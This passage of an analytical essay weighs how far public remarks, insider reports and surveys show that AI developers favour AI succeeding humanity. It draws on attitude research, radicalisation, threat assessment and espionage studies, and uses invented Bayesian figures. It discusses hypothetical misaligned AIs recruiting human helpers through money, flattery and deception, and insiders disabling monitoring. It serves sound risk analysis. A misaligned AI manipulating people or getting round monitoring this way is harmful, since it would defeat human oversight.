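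Another of Altman's remarks is easy to misclassify. La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* quotes him as once saying that he supposes his brain will be uploaded to the cloud, and lists this among technology leaders' fantasies of transcendence. He may well look forward to it, but "I suppose" expresses an expectation. He is also talking about his own survival, which is nearly the opposite of wanting people to make way for AI.

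### What a denial or clarification can show

Thiel's "Yes" was a clarification, and so was Sutton's statement to Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point". How much a listener should infer from such statements depends on when the speaker makes them, what they contradict, and what the speaker loses by making them.

An immediate correction is more informative because the speaker doesn't yet know how people will react. Hinton added, unprompted, that he hoped he was wrong as soon as he had made his forecast. A correction that comes after a week of angry headlines is less informative, since a sincere successionist would also issue one to protect his reputation. A late correction can still be sincere, though, because someone whom a reporter has misquoted can't object until the story is out. Thiel's case falls in between. He said yes before there was any outrage, but only after his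 host had expressed surprise twice, and by then anyone would have noticed which answer was safe.

A denial can also dispute either the words or the view. Suppose a newspaper quotes an executive as saying at a dinner that people should make way for AI. If she replies "I never said that", other guests or a recording could contradict her. If she replies that she has always believed in human flourishing, that evidence wouldn't disprove it, because she could believe that and still have made the remark. The second reply may be sincere, but it doesn't address whether the quotation is accurate. Sutton's clarification likewise concerned his view, not his words.

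A denial, like the remark itself, is stronger evidence when a false one would be risky. As an invented example, suppose reporters attribute a successionist remark to 200 people, half of whom made it. If denying it carries no risk, perhaps 30 of the 100 who said it would deny it, along with 40 of the 100 who didn't. A denial then lowers the chance that a particular person said it only from 50 to 43 per cent. If a recording might surface, the same 40 innocent people could still safely deny it, but perhaps only 4 of those who said it would dare. A denial would then lower the chance to about 9 per cent.

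The penalty can be disapproval instead of exposure. Guillaume Verdon, for example, would risk disapproval by telling e/acc's supporters that he would accept slower progress. By this standard, the most informative part of Thiel's answer was about changing bodies and hearts. He risked nothing by agreeing that humanity should survive. But Douthat, a devout Catholic, was likely to disapprove of a radical remaking of the body, so Thiel probably meant what he said about it.

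### Why silence is weak evidence

In the first of the invented cases, 70 of the people who made the remark stay silent and so do 60 of those who didn't. Silence then raises the chance that a given person said it only from 50 to 54 per cent, because famous people have many motives for saying nothing. Replying spreads the story to people who had missed it, lawyers usually advise against it, and answering every strange claim would take too much time. These reasons apply to Thiel's silence about the pause as much as to Larry Page's about the argument with Musk. Thiel may also have a further reason. The columnist at WORLD notes that Thiel has drawn on the philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought that earlier philosophers had hidden their real meaning on purpose. An admirer of that practice might be content to leave people guessing.

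Silence is stronger evidence that someone holds a view attributed to them if they promptly correct every other misquotation, or if they were asked about it directly in a setting where an answer was normal and safe. Even then, silence should not count against someone whose denial would also have counted against them, because an accuser who treats both as signs of guilt has already made up their mind.

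### The same test for critics and enthusiasts

People interpret remarks about succession according to the speaker's reputation. When Musk posted in 2025 that humanity increasingly appears to be a biological bootloader, readers who knew his warnings could take it as another one. If Richard Sutton had posted the same thing, many readers would have added it to his case for succession. It is reasonable to consider a speaker's past statements, since they are evidence of what he means now, but readers are biased if they look up a critic's and not an enthusiast's.

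A fairer procedure is to hide the speaker's name and classify the words together with what the speaker said immediately before and after. Musk's 2014 post is then a fear, his 2025 post is only a forecast, and Altman's essay is a wish for merger. Thiel's answer is a wish for both survival and transformation. The three men sound fairly similar on changing what humans are, since Musk and Altman have both recommended merging with machines. The public reacted to them very differently, more because of Thiel's visible pause than because of their opinions.

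The second step is to reveal the speaker's name and check the record, with the same effort for each speaker. Musk's older warnings make an innocent reading of his 2025 post more likely. They don't clear him permanently, because people change their minds and he now has a large stake in building what he warned about. Thiel's long interest in defeating death explains his hesitation better than an interest in extinction does. If the word "unfortunately", which Musk wrote eleven years earlier, softens his 2025 post, then the "Yes" that Thiel gave a few seconds after hesitating should count in Thiel's favour.

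## Reports about unnamed insiders, and what surveys measure

Thiel, Musk and Altman spoke or wrote where anyone could check their words. Other claims about successionism concern unnamed AI researchers who, according to a colleague or a critic, hold the view in private.

### Lanier's few, and Krueger's evidence to Parliament

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft and one of the founders of virtual reality, made the best-known of these claims. He raised the subject in *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You*, a New Yorker essay that his website dates to 22 March 2025, and again that October, when David A. Price interviewed him for the Wall Street Journal essay on "cheerful apocalyptics". *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's article for Futurism, repeats the main quotations. Lanier described a feeling that the public can't be trusted on the subject,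 because a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour their own kind "when clearly what we should do is get out of the way". He added that few people believe this, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence".

Lanier has spent decades among the people he describes, so he is well placed to hear such talk. He is also one of Silicon Valley's best-known critics, and in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget* he had already accused its culture of valuing machines above people. He therefore has reason to notice these remarks and perhaps to present them in the worst light. But he also says that the believers are few, which someone trying to spread alarm would be unlikely to volunteer, so that part of his account deserves some trust.

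His claim about their influence is harder to assess, because he doesn't name them or their jobs. It may also reflect whom he meets. A famous technologist mostly meets senior people, so the successionists he knows would tend to be senior even if the view were equally common among junior staff.

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, made a similar claim on 2 February 2026 to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, whose *Evidence* (2026) is the official transcript. A member asked what to make of companies that warn about their own products and develop them anyway. Krueger said that companies think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and that they want to make a lot of money. He said some people also hope that AI will replace humanity, and regard this as "the natural next step in evolution".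 He called this "an incredibly antisocial attitude".

Krueger has been in the field since before OpenAI existed, and he initiated the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He told the committee that the world should stop making advanced AI chips, and a story about engineers who want humanity gone helps that case. He cited "many public comments to this effect" from people in the industry and did not claim inside knowledge, so others can check what he said. He didn't list the comments, and the best known are by Sutton, Verdon and a few others covered in earlier sections.

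Krueger's wording also echoes the story about Larry Page. He was testifying beside Tegmark, who published Page's view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step", and he referred to something Tegmark had just said about robots as a new species. Part of Krueger's evidence may therefore come from the same party in Napa.

### Estimates of how many

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote in the online essay *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that "a surprising number of people" he had met would apparently accept causing human extinction if it served another of their aims. He estimated that they make up more than 1 per cent of AI developers.

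*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, quotes larger estimates from Critch. He estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that we should accept going extinct, as most species do. About another 10 per cent are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally better than us and the universe will improve if it takes our place. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up about 15 per cent of the profession. This is consistent with his earlier figure of "more than 1 per cent", but an estimate that could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent is loose. The commentary doesn't explain how he arrived at the new figures, and in the earlier essay he was going by people he had met.

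The commentary's main argument is about utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter whose. If AIs became sentient and could produce far more happiness than a person from the same amount of electricity, a strict utilitarian would have to give them nearly everything. The commentary claims that "a large fraction" of the people developing AI hold this theory or lean heavily towards it, and are therefore a danger.

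The evidence for that fraction is thin. It consists mostly of links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, including a shared house and two marriages among people connected with Anthropic. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the individuals it names would endorse extinction. It also uses Critch's estimate, which was about AI professionals in general, to support a claim about AI leadership. Its contributors have an interest in making utilitarianism look frightening, because they recommend a rival moral theory, Eigenism, in which people rightly care more about those they are connected to. They are right that a principle can commit somebody to a conclusion he hasn't faced. But plenty of people who accept a moral theory abandon it when it would require something terrible, so the number of utilitarians doesn't show how many people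 are successionists.

Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, is the only AI company employee the commentary cites for opinions he had voiced himself. He posted opinions on X that the commentary calls accelerationist, and shortly afterwards announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". This is better evidence of one man's belief than Lanier's or Critch's reports about colleagues they don't name, although he may not have expected to lose his job over the posts. It is very little evidence of how many others agree.

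AI Frontiers takes the episode as a sign that others in the industry privately hold the same opinions. They may, but the episode is at least as good a sign that such opinions are unwelcome in the company.

### Selection and retelling

Lanier and Critch move in different circles, and the guests who talked to Vox's reporter in New York said similar things, so it is safe to conclude that people in some parts of the AI world say humanity should make way for AI. Reports of this kind can't establish much more. An anonymous remark at lunch could be a conviction, a provocation or a joke, and readers can't look up an unnamed speaker's earlier statements or ask a follow-up question, which were the best tests available for Sutton and Thiel.

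Numbers based on acquaintances can also be skewed by who those acquaintances are. Critch writes about human extinction for a living. People who think extinction would be acceptable have a reason to seek him out and argue, while engineers who have never thought about it would talk to him about something else, so he probably meets more successionists than their share of the profession would predict. The bias could run the other way if people hide the view from someone who would be appalled by it. Krueger told the committee that for most of his career researchers feared for their jobs if they even talked about the risk of extinction. Taboos like that make what people in the field say an unreliable guide to what they think, and the error could run in either direction.

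The reports also overlap. Critch and Krueger wrote a long paper together, as the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* mentions, so they have probably compared notes about their colleagues. Landymore and the AI Frontiers commentary both rely on Sutton and Page for their best examples. A reader of all the reports could think he had learned of a dozen successionists after reading about the same four or five several times.

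The claim tends to get bigger with each retelling. Lanier said the believers were few, but Landymore introduces his words by saying that "many AI researchers" complain about people's loyalty to their species. The headline describes top figures in the industry as "secretly hoping" that AI will wipe us out. Yet Sutton, the most prominent person in the article, states his views publicly, and Landymore notes that he doesn't make the decisions at a big tech firm. The AI Frontiers commentary states that Page argued to Musk that AIs should replace humans. Tegmark's account is milder: Page welcomed digital life and wanted it left free.

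Scholars also repeat such claims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how people might lose control of AI, states that ideas about AI succeeding humanity "have gradually gained momentum". Its only source for this is an article by Sigal Samuel, the Vox reporter who attended Faggella's New York symposium. Attendance at one evening event can't establish a trend, since nobody counted successionists ten years earlier. The same paper mentions Way of the Future, a church founded in 2015 to worship an AI godhead, and notes that some of these movements may not have lasted long.

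### What researchers have been asked

A survey could in principle do better than a well-connected person's impressions, because the pollster chooses the sample and asks everybody the same question. The largest survey of AI researchers is often quoted in this debate, but it did not ask whether AI should succeed humanity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran it in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority with high estimates pulled the average up to about 16 per cent.

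This is a forecast, the weakest of the four kinds of claim about succession. Hinton and Moravec could both have given a high number, Hinton with dread and Moravec with equanimity, and the survey would have recorded them as agreeing. The 16 per cent is an average of probabilities, so it does not show what share of researchers expect the outcome, let alone what share would welcome it.

Another survey question, about how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level AI would be, gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" result. A respondent who thought extinction would be fine therefore had no option that expressed that view.

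No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity. The results of such a survey would depend a good deal on who was sampled. *Thousands of AI Authors* covered people who publish, while Lanier was talking about a small, influential group, and the two populations may have little in common. In late 2024 the blogger behind *My hobby running deranged surveys* asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the biggest AI research conference, what AGI stands for, and only 63 per cent knew. People who have never come across the term have probably not formed a view about whether AGI should succeed humanity.

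### What the public has been asked

Pollsters have asked the public many questions that sound like this one. The closest in wording comes from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February. Respondents chose between two statements. Eighty per cent chose the one that begins "AI should serve people, not replace them", 10 per cent chose the other and 10 per cent were not sure.

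Nothing in the poll suggests that those 10 per cent are successionists. The first statement also calls for limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy rights and legal liability for AI companies. The second is about moving fast and keeping regulation light, and it doesn't mention replacing anyone. A voter who dislikes regulation could easily pick it and still be horrified by the end of humanity. When FLI asked people in the same poll whether they agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, only 4 per cent disagreed, though 14 per cent were not sure. Agree-or-disagree questions have their own bias, since people tend to agree with the statements pollsters show them.

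A poll that conservative organisations ran the previous autumn found a much higher figure. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025), 41 per cent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, was a partner in the survey. Successionism includes handing the leading role to machines while people live on, so the poll is relevant here. But respondents were comparing AI with politicians, whom many of them despise, and the proposal didn't make clear whether voters could take the power back. In the FLI poll, which covered all ages, only 11 per cent preferred AI that runs "with more independence" to AI under human control.

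Some polls have asked about human extinction, usually whether people expect it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. The "don't care" in the headline refers to the quarter of voters who expect extinction but left AI out of their top two. People can care a good deal about extinction and still put food prices and medical costs first, particularly if they think they can do nothing to prevent it.

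*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people rated how positive or negative it would be if AI did various things within ten years. "Destroys humanity" averaged −43.4 per cent, almost the same as "leads to personal loneliness" (−43.5) and slightly less negative than "knows my secrets" (−45.7). It is very unlikely that people think human extinction is about as bad as being lonely. They also thought it improbable that AI would destroy humanity, and perhaps they were marking how much each idea bothered them at the moment. The moderate average is therefore not evidence that part of the public would be content to go extinct.

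### Careless answers and small percentages

Even a perfectly worded question can overstate support for a rare view, because some respondents don't read the question. Several surveys, for example, had suggested that a large share of Americans thought violence against political opponents could be justified. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and colleagues (2022) tested this in four survey experiments. They described specific violent acts, because earlier questions had been vague, and checked whether respondents had taken in what they read. The median of the earlier estimates was 18.5 per cent, while the median of theirs was 2.9 per cent. Much of the apparent support had come from people who were clicking more or less at random.

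The same thing would happen with successionism. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity, yes or no. Of these, 900 read the question, and nine of them (1 per cent) say yes. The other 100 click at random, and 50 of them land on yes. The pollster reports almost 6 per cent support, though 50 of the 59 supporters never read the question. If attention checks remove 80 of the careless respondents, the figure falls to about 2 per cent, which is still double the true figure. These numbers are invented, but random clicking does inflate rare opinions most, because it pulls the share answering yes towards a half.

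Single-digit survey results call for caution. A blogger found that 6 per cent of Americans in an online panel thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75 per cent thought it was a bad one. The question did not ask about being replaced by it, and the blogger warned that respondents may be trolling and that wording can have a huge effect. When the question was about AI that improves itself, support doubled to 12 per cent. In the same series of polls, 5 per cent of respondents identified Sam Altman as a musician, an actor or a member of Congress. Some of those were probably honest guesses, but 6 per cent is not far above that level of noise.

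Critch's estimates contain no careless responses, since he wasn't running a poll. A survey of AI company staff would, though probably fewer than a survey of a paid panel. It would need to ask separately whether respondents expect AI to replace humanity, whether they could accept it and whether they would want it, and to specify what happens to the people alive at the time. It would also have to be anonymous, because employees who remember Druggan would not otherwise answer honestly. But an anonymous survey can't test Lanier's claim that a handful of people in powerful positions hold the view. If it found 20 successionists in a company of 2,000, nobody could tell whether one of them ran the company.

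## Whether stated views predict what people do

Even an honest survey of AI developers would record only their stated views. Nobody can yet compare those views with what developers would do if a misaligned AI needed help, because there is no public record of anyone facing that choice. But psychologists have measured how well people's views predict their behaviour in general, and other researchers have studied people who turned to terrorism, attacked public figures or spied on their own countries. These people are partly comparable to someone who might help a misaligned AI.

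### Attitudes, intentions and acts

Psychologists distinguish attitudes, which are likes and dislikes, from intentions, which are plans to act. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) pooled 88 earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour, which means that attitudes accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Intentions predicted behaviour better in a larger review by Sheeran, which Prestwich (2015) summarises. Across 422 studies and 82,107 people, they accounted for 28 per cent of the variation.

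The lower figure applies to most successionist remarks. Someone who accepts or prefers succession, as Sutton and Moravec do, has expressed an attitude, not an intention to help an AI against people. Someone who only forecasts succession, as Hinton does, has expressed neither.

These correlations don't prove that the views cause the behaviour. Habit may explain both why a woman runs every morning and why she says she intends to run tomorrow. To test whether intentions affect behaviour, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75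 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, add that statistical simulations also suggest that changing people's intentions does not guarantee a change in what they do. A speaker who convinced engineers that succession would be good would probably change their opinions more than their behaviour.

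### Which attitudes predict behaviour best

Some attitudes predict behaviour much better than others. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) pooled 41 studies in which people gave their opinion of something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a plan for compulsory university exams, and then had a chance to act on it. The average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.52, but it ranged from −0.24 to 0.81 across the 128 groups of participants. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable and came easily to mind. This is a reason to give more weight to a view someone has held for decades, as Moravec has, than to one tried out at a party.

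Attitudes towards an act predicted behaviour better (average correlation 0.58) than attitudes towards a thing (0.44). Opinions about whether AI should inherit the world are attitudes towards a thing. A view on whether an engineer should lift a particular system's restrictions would be much closer to an attitude towards an act, but successionists rarely express one. The nearest example so far is the biologist at Faggella's symposium who wanted to take AI "off the leash".

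Stated views also predicted actions better when people spoke and acted in similar settings. The correlation averaged 0.54 when both settings were public or both were private, and 0.37 when they clearly didn't match. In one of the pooled experiments, by Leippe and Elkin, students gave their opinions on a proposed change at their university. Among students whom the change would affect, the correlation was 0.74 if they expected no further discussion, but only 0.08 if they expected to discuss their opinions with a researcher later. Each group had only 28 students, so these figures are imprecise. But the result suggests that people who expect an audience adjust what they say, and that what they say then is a poor guide to what they do alone. Most known successionist remarks come from lectures, interviews and parties, whereas someone helping a misaligned AI would probably do it in secret.

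Direct experience, which many psychologists expect to strengthen the link between attitudes and behavior, gave mixed results. Groups who had handled the object showed a weaker correlation than groups who had only heard about it, and experience strengthened the correlation only after Glasman and Albarracín adjusted for other differences between the studies. Nobody has direct experience of AI succeeding humanity. People who had heard only one side of a question acted on their attitudes more consistently than people who had heard both, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.43. This may not make a successionist whose friends all agree with him more likely to act on his view, because a real AI that had begun to harm people would be a powerful argument against it, and he would meet that argument just when he had to decide.

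Almost all of these studies took place in laboratories with college students, and about half the groups dealt with fairly trivial objects such as puzzles. The longest wait between giving an opinion and acting on it was about two weeks. The findings help rank evidence, for example by giving more weight to stable views than to passing ones. They can't establish how likely an AI researcher is to betray other people, a far more serious act that might come years after the remark.

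### Radical opinion and radical action

Research on terrorism deals with acts that are more comparable in seriousness. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, argue that radical opinion and radical action are separate, and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel a personal duty to be violent. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists who target civilians. A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other, and can skip levels on either.

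McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Polls suggested that at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. The number who had acted was perhaps in the hundreds. The 99 per cent figure is rough, and the true share who act may be higher because careless answers inflate small percentages in polls, as they did in the surveys of American support for political violence. If only 1 per cent of respondents really held the opinion, a few hundred people acting on it would be a few per cent of those who held it.

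McCauley and Moskalenko also emphasise that many people without radical ideas join in violence out of love for a friend, for status or to escape personal problems. Their later chapter, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), cites surveys in which willingness to act within the law and willingness to break it were separate dimensions. But these surveys measured what people said they would do, so they can't show how many would do it.

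A study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, described in the 2017 article, compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 radicals who had similar grievances but weren't violent. The terrorists had a simpler, shallower understanding of Islam, while the radicals were more likely to have been to university and to have taken part in protests. If the pattern holds for successionists, a worked-out philosophy like Sutton's is no sign of danger and may even be mildly reassuring. However, the researchers interviewed 20 of the radicals but relied on court records and news reports for the terrorists, and people have a better chance to sound thoughtful in an interview.

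McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few extremists act. For months, Humam al-Balawi only posted violent jihadist material online. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, and he went on to blow himself up at an American intelligence base in Afghanistan. This part of the research is less comforting when applied to AI, because most people who approve of terrorism have no access to a worthwhile target, while an engineer at an AI company may already have access to systems he could unlock for a misaligned AI.

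Opinion seems to lead to action more directly in some people who act alone. McCauley and Moskalenko call one type "caring-compelled", meaning people with ordinary social lives and unusual sympathy for victims of injustice. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. An engineer who became convinced that a particular AI system was suffering might act out of similar sympathy, whether or not he thought AI should replace humanity.

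### Making a threat and posing one

Police who protect public figures have had to learn which alarming statements to worry about. In 1995 guidance from the US Office of Justice Programs, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden drew the central distinction between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats don't pose one, some who pose a threat never make one, and only some people do both.

In 1999 Fein and Vossekuil published a study for the US Secret Service of the 83 people known to have attacked a prominent American, or come close to it, since 1949. These people rarely had political motives, according to passages quoted by the political science website Good Authority. Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert Kennedy, was the only one acting alone whose main motive might count as political. In every case, though, the attack followed a process of thinking and preparation that made sense in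 hindsight, and an observer could often have noticed it. An investigator would therefore learn more from a person's preparations than from their political opinions.

The study included only people who had attacked or nearly attacked someone, so it can't show what share of people with violent opinions go on to attack someone. Its account of motives may also be specific to its period. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, a guest post by one of the researchers who updated the work, covers 56 later attacks and reports as its most striking finding that hardly any of the attackers wanted fame.

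A successionist remark is weaker evidence of what someone will do than a threat is, because someone making a threat says they will act. If threats don't reliably predict attacks, a general opinion about the future of intelligence should be even worse at predicting collaboration with a misaligned AI. People who would help such an AI also have good reason to keep quiet about it, and may never have made a successionist remark.

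### Why insiders betray

The closest comparison is with spies, who are trusted insiders secretly helping an adversary. In a study of why Americans spied, Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. The estimate can't include undiscovered spies.

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, examined 209 cases for a US Defense Department research centre and assigned each person a main motive. The table gives the percentage of spies with each motive, grouped by when they began spying.

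| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Coercion | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Successionist conviction would belong under divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States. Pure ideology accounts for only part of the 35 per cent, because the category includes people who wanted to help a country they had ties to as well as Communists and supporters of terrorist groups. Most of the recent spies also had more than one motive. Herbig's team worked from published sources, and she warns that spies tend to describe their motives generously after arrest.

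The trend is also uncertain. Taylor and Snow thought ideology was becoming less important. But The Washington Times (2008), citing an earlier edition of Herbig's work, reported that ideology or allegiance was the main motive for 17 of the 37 Americans who had spied since 1990, and money for 10. Nine years later, with more cases and a wider definition of espionage, ideology or allegiance was the main motive for 24 of 67 people, and money for 25.

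If collaborators resembled recent spies, perhaps a third would act mainly out of loyalty to another side, and the rest would act for money, revenge or approval. That is enough to take conviction seriously, but anyone who looked only for successionists would miss most potential collaborators. The figures don't show how often believers act on their views, because they cover only people who spied, and nobody has counted those who felt the same loyalties and did nothing.

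People can be recruited to help a cause they don't share, as in one of Herbig's cases. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for a Chinese contact, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Kuo paid for their trips to Las Vegas and for Bergersen's gambling, and told him that his information would go to Taiwan when it was going to mainland China. A misaligned AI could likewise offer a helper money and flattery and lie about whom he was helping. He would not be a collaborator in the strict sense, but he could do just as much damage, and nobody could have predicted it from his opinions about succession.

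### What the named speakers have done

The decisions of technologists whose remarks have caused alarm might show how committed they are, but people with very different attitudes to AI have often done the same thing. Peter Thiel, Musk and Page all put money into DeepMind, the London company whose founders set out in 2010 to build AGI, although Thiel was worried about technological stagnation, Musk was afraid of AI and Page looked forward to digital life. According to Metz and colleagues, Thiel and his firm were its first major investors, with £1.4 million. Musk invested about two years later, after its co-founder Demis Hassabis had pointed out to him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Page then saw DeepMind's software playing Atari games and wanted the company for Google.

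The terms of the sale are better evidence of Page's motives, but they aren't conclusive either. Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it produced. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million. This counts a little against the idea that Page wanted machines free of human supervision above all else, since an owner with that aim would have had a reason to refuse the board.

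But Google may also have agreed because a promise was cheaper than outbidding Facebook. Page may have welcomed the military ban for its own sake, since Tegmark reports that he feared a military takeover. Or he may have thought the board would never matter because AGI was a long way off. Google did keep its promise to set up the board, which first met on 14 August 2015, about a month after the quarrel in Napa, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. If the board had later forbidden something profitable and Page had obeyed, that would have been strong evidence that he accepted oversight. Overruling the board to give a machine more freedom would have been strong evidence that he held successionist views.

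The other speakers' careers are similarly ambiguous. Sutton, Altman, Verdon and Musk have all founded organisations to build AI or the computers it runs on, but motives such as money or curiosity would explain this just as well as a belief that AI should succeed humanity.

None of the critics and reporters covered in earlier sections documents a case of anyone harming people because of a belief that AI should replace humanity. Vox, Torres, Krueger and the AI Frontiers commentary all had reason to mention any case they knew of, but their examples are talks, posts, investments and conversations. The lack of examples is weaker evidence than a systematic search that found none. It is also what one would expect even if some successionists were dangerous, because until recently no AI system could have made much use of a human helper.

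### Rare acts by well-placed people

One objection to all of these comparisons is that averages don't matter here. Lanier worried about a few people "in stations of great influence", and one of them could do more harm than a thousand ordinary believers. The objection is partly right. Suppose 1,000 of a profession's 10,000 members are successionists, and ten of those 1,000 are the only members who would help a misaligned AI. The correlation between holding the view and acting on it would be only about 0.09, because the other 990 successionists would do nothing. So a weak correlation can't rule out a connection that matters.

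The example assumes the connection, but the evidence on rare acts doesn't show one nearly as strong. Most of Herbig's spies had other main motives, and so did almost all the lone attackers in the Secret Service study. Powerful people may differ from the averages, but there is no data on powerful people in this position. They might be more likely to act on a conviction because they are used to getting their way, or less likely because they have more to lose and more people watching them.

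An executive could also help a misaligned AI through decisions within his authority, such as shortening a safety test, dismissing a warning from staff or giving a system more access than it needs. Most radicals never go from holding an opinion to breaking the law, but he would not need to break it. Ordinary research on attitudes therefore applies better to these decisions than research on terrorists does, so his opinion of how tightly people should control AI might well affect them. Such decisions leave records whether or not they amount to collaboration, so colleagues and regulators could examine what he had approved instead of guessing from his remarks.

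## How much evidence should be needed before treating a remark as a sign of risk

Outsiders rarely see records of what an executive has approved, so a remark may be their only evidence about him. How suspicious it should make them depends largely on how often people who would never help a misaligned AI say the same thing.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI and one in 1,000 of them, or 100 people, would collaborate with a misaligned AI if the occasion arose. Half of these 100 have made a successionist remark. So have 5 per cent of the other 99,900, because they were joking, wanted to impress somebody, or hold the view but would never act on it. That makes 50 potential collaborators and 4,995 others, so the chance that someone who has made such a remark would collaborate is 50 in 5,045, or about 1 per cent.

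The remark is ten times as common among collaborators as among the others, so its likelihood ratio is ten. Multiplying the odds before the remark, 1 to 999, by ten gives 10 to 999, which is the same 1 per cent. After the remark, the speaker is ten times as likely to be a collaborator, but there is still a 99 per cent chance that he isn't one. Anyone who watched only for remarks would also miss the 50 collaborators who never made one.

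A remark known only from a report is weaker evidence. Suppose a successionist remark has a 60 per cent chance of being reported, and reports wrongly attribute such a remark to 2 per cent of the people who never made one. Reports would then name 31 of the 100 collaborators, one of them by mistake, and about 4,895 of the others. The likelihood ratio falls to about 6.3, and the chance that a person named in a report is a collaborator falls to about 0.6 per cent. Nearly two in five of the people named would never have made such a remark, even with an error rate of only 2 per cent, because far more people never made one than did.

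Now suppose that one of the people named has also secretly switched off the monitoring on an AI system. Say that one in five collaborators would do this and one in 1,000 of the others, a likelihood ratio of 200. If the report and the conduct are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the chance that the person is a collaborator rises to about 56 per cent. Without the report, the conduct would have raised it only to 17 per cent. So a report that means very little by itself can matter a good deal once there is other evidence.

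But the remark and the conduct may not be independent. An engineer who thinks AI deserves more freedom, but would never knowingly harm anyone, might be more likely than his colleagues both to talk about succession and to switch off monitoring he considers unnecessary. If that made the conduct four times as common among the innocent people named in reports, its ratio would fall from 200 to 50, and the chance would be about 24 per cent.

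The starting figure is the least certain, because there is no record of anyone having had the chance to collaborate. Taylor and Snow's estimate for treason, fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets, suggests it could be much lower than one in 1,000. It could also be higher, because that estimate leaves out spies who were never caught, and because people in some circles openly admire the idea of succession. The table changes only the starting figure.

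| Chance before any evidence | Remark heard directly | Remark reported | Conduct alone | Report and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% | 67% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 17% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 2% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.006% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

If one person in 100 would collaborate, someone heard directly making such a remark has a one in eleven chance of being a person who would, and most employers would want to look into that. If only one in 100,000 would, then even someone who reportedly made the remark and also switched off the monitoring is almost certainly not a collaborator, though his employer would still want to know why he switched it off.

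### How courts, intelligence analysts and vetting officials treat words

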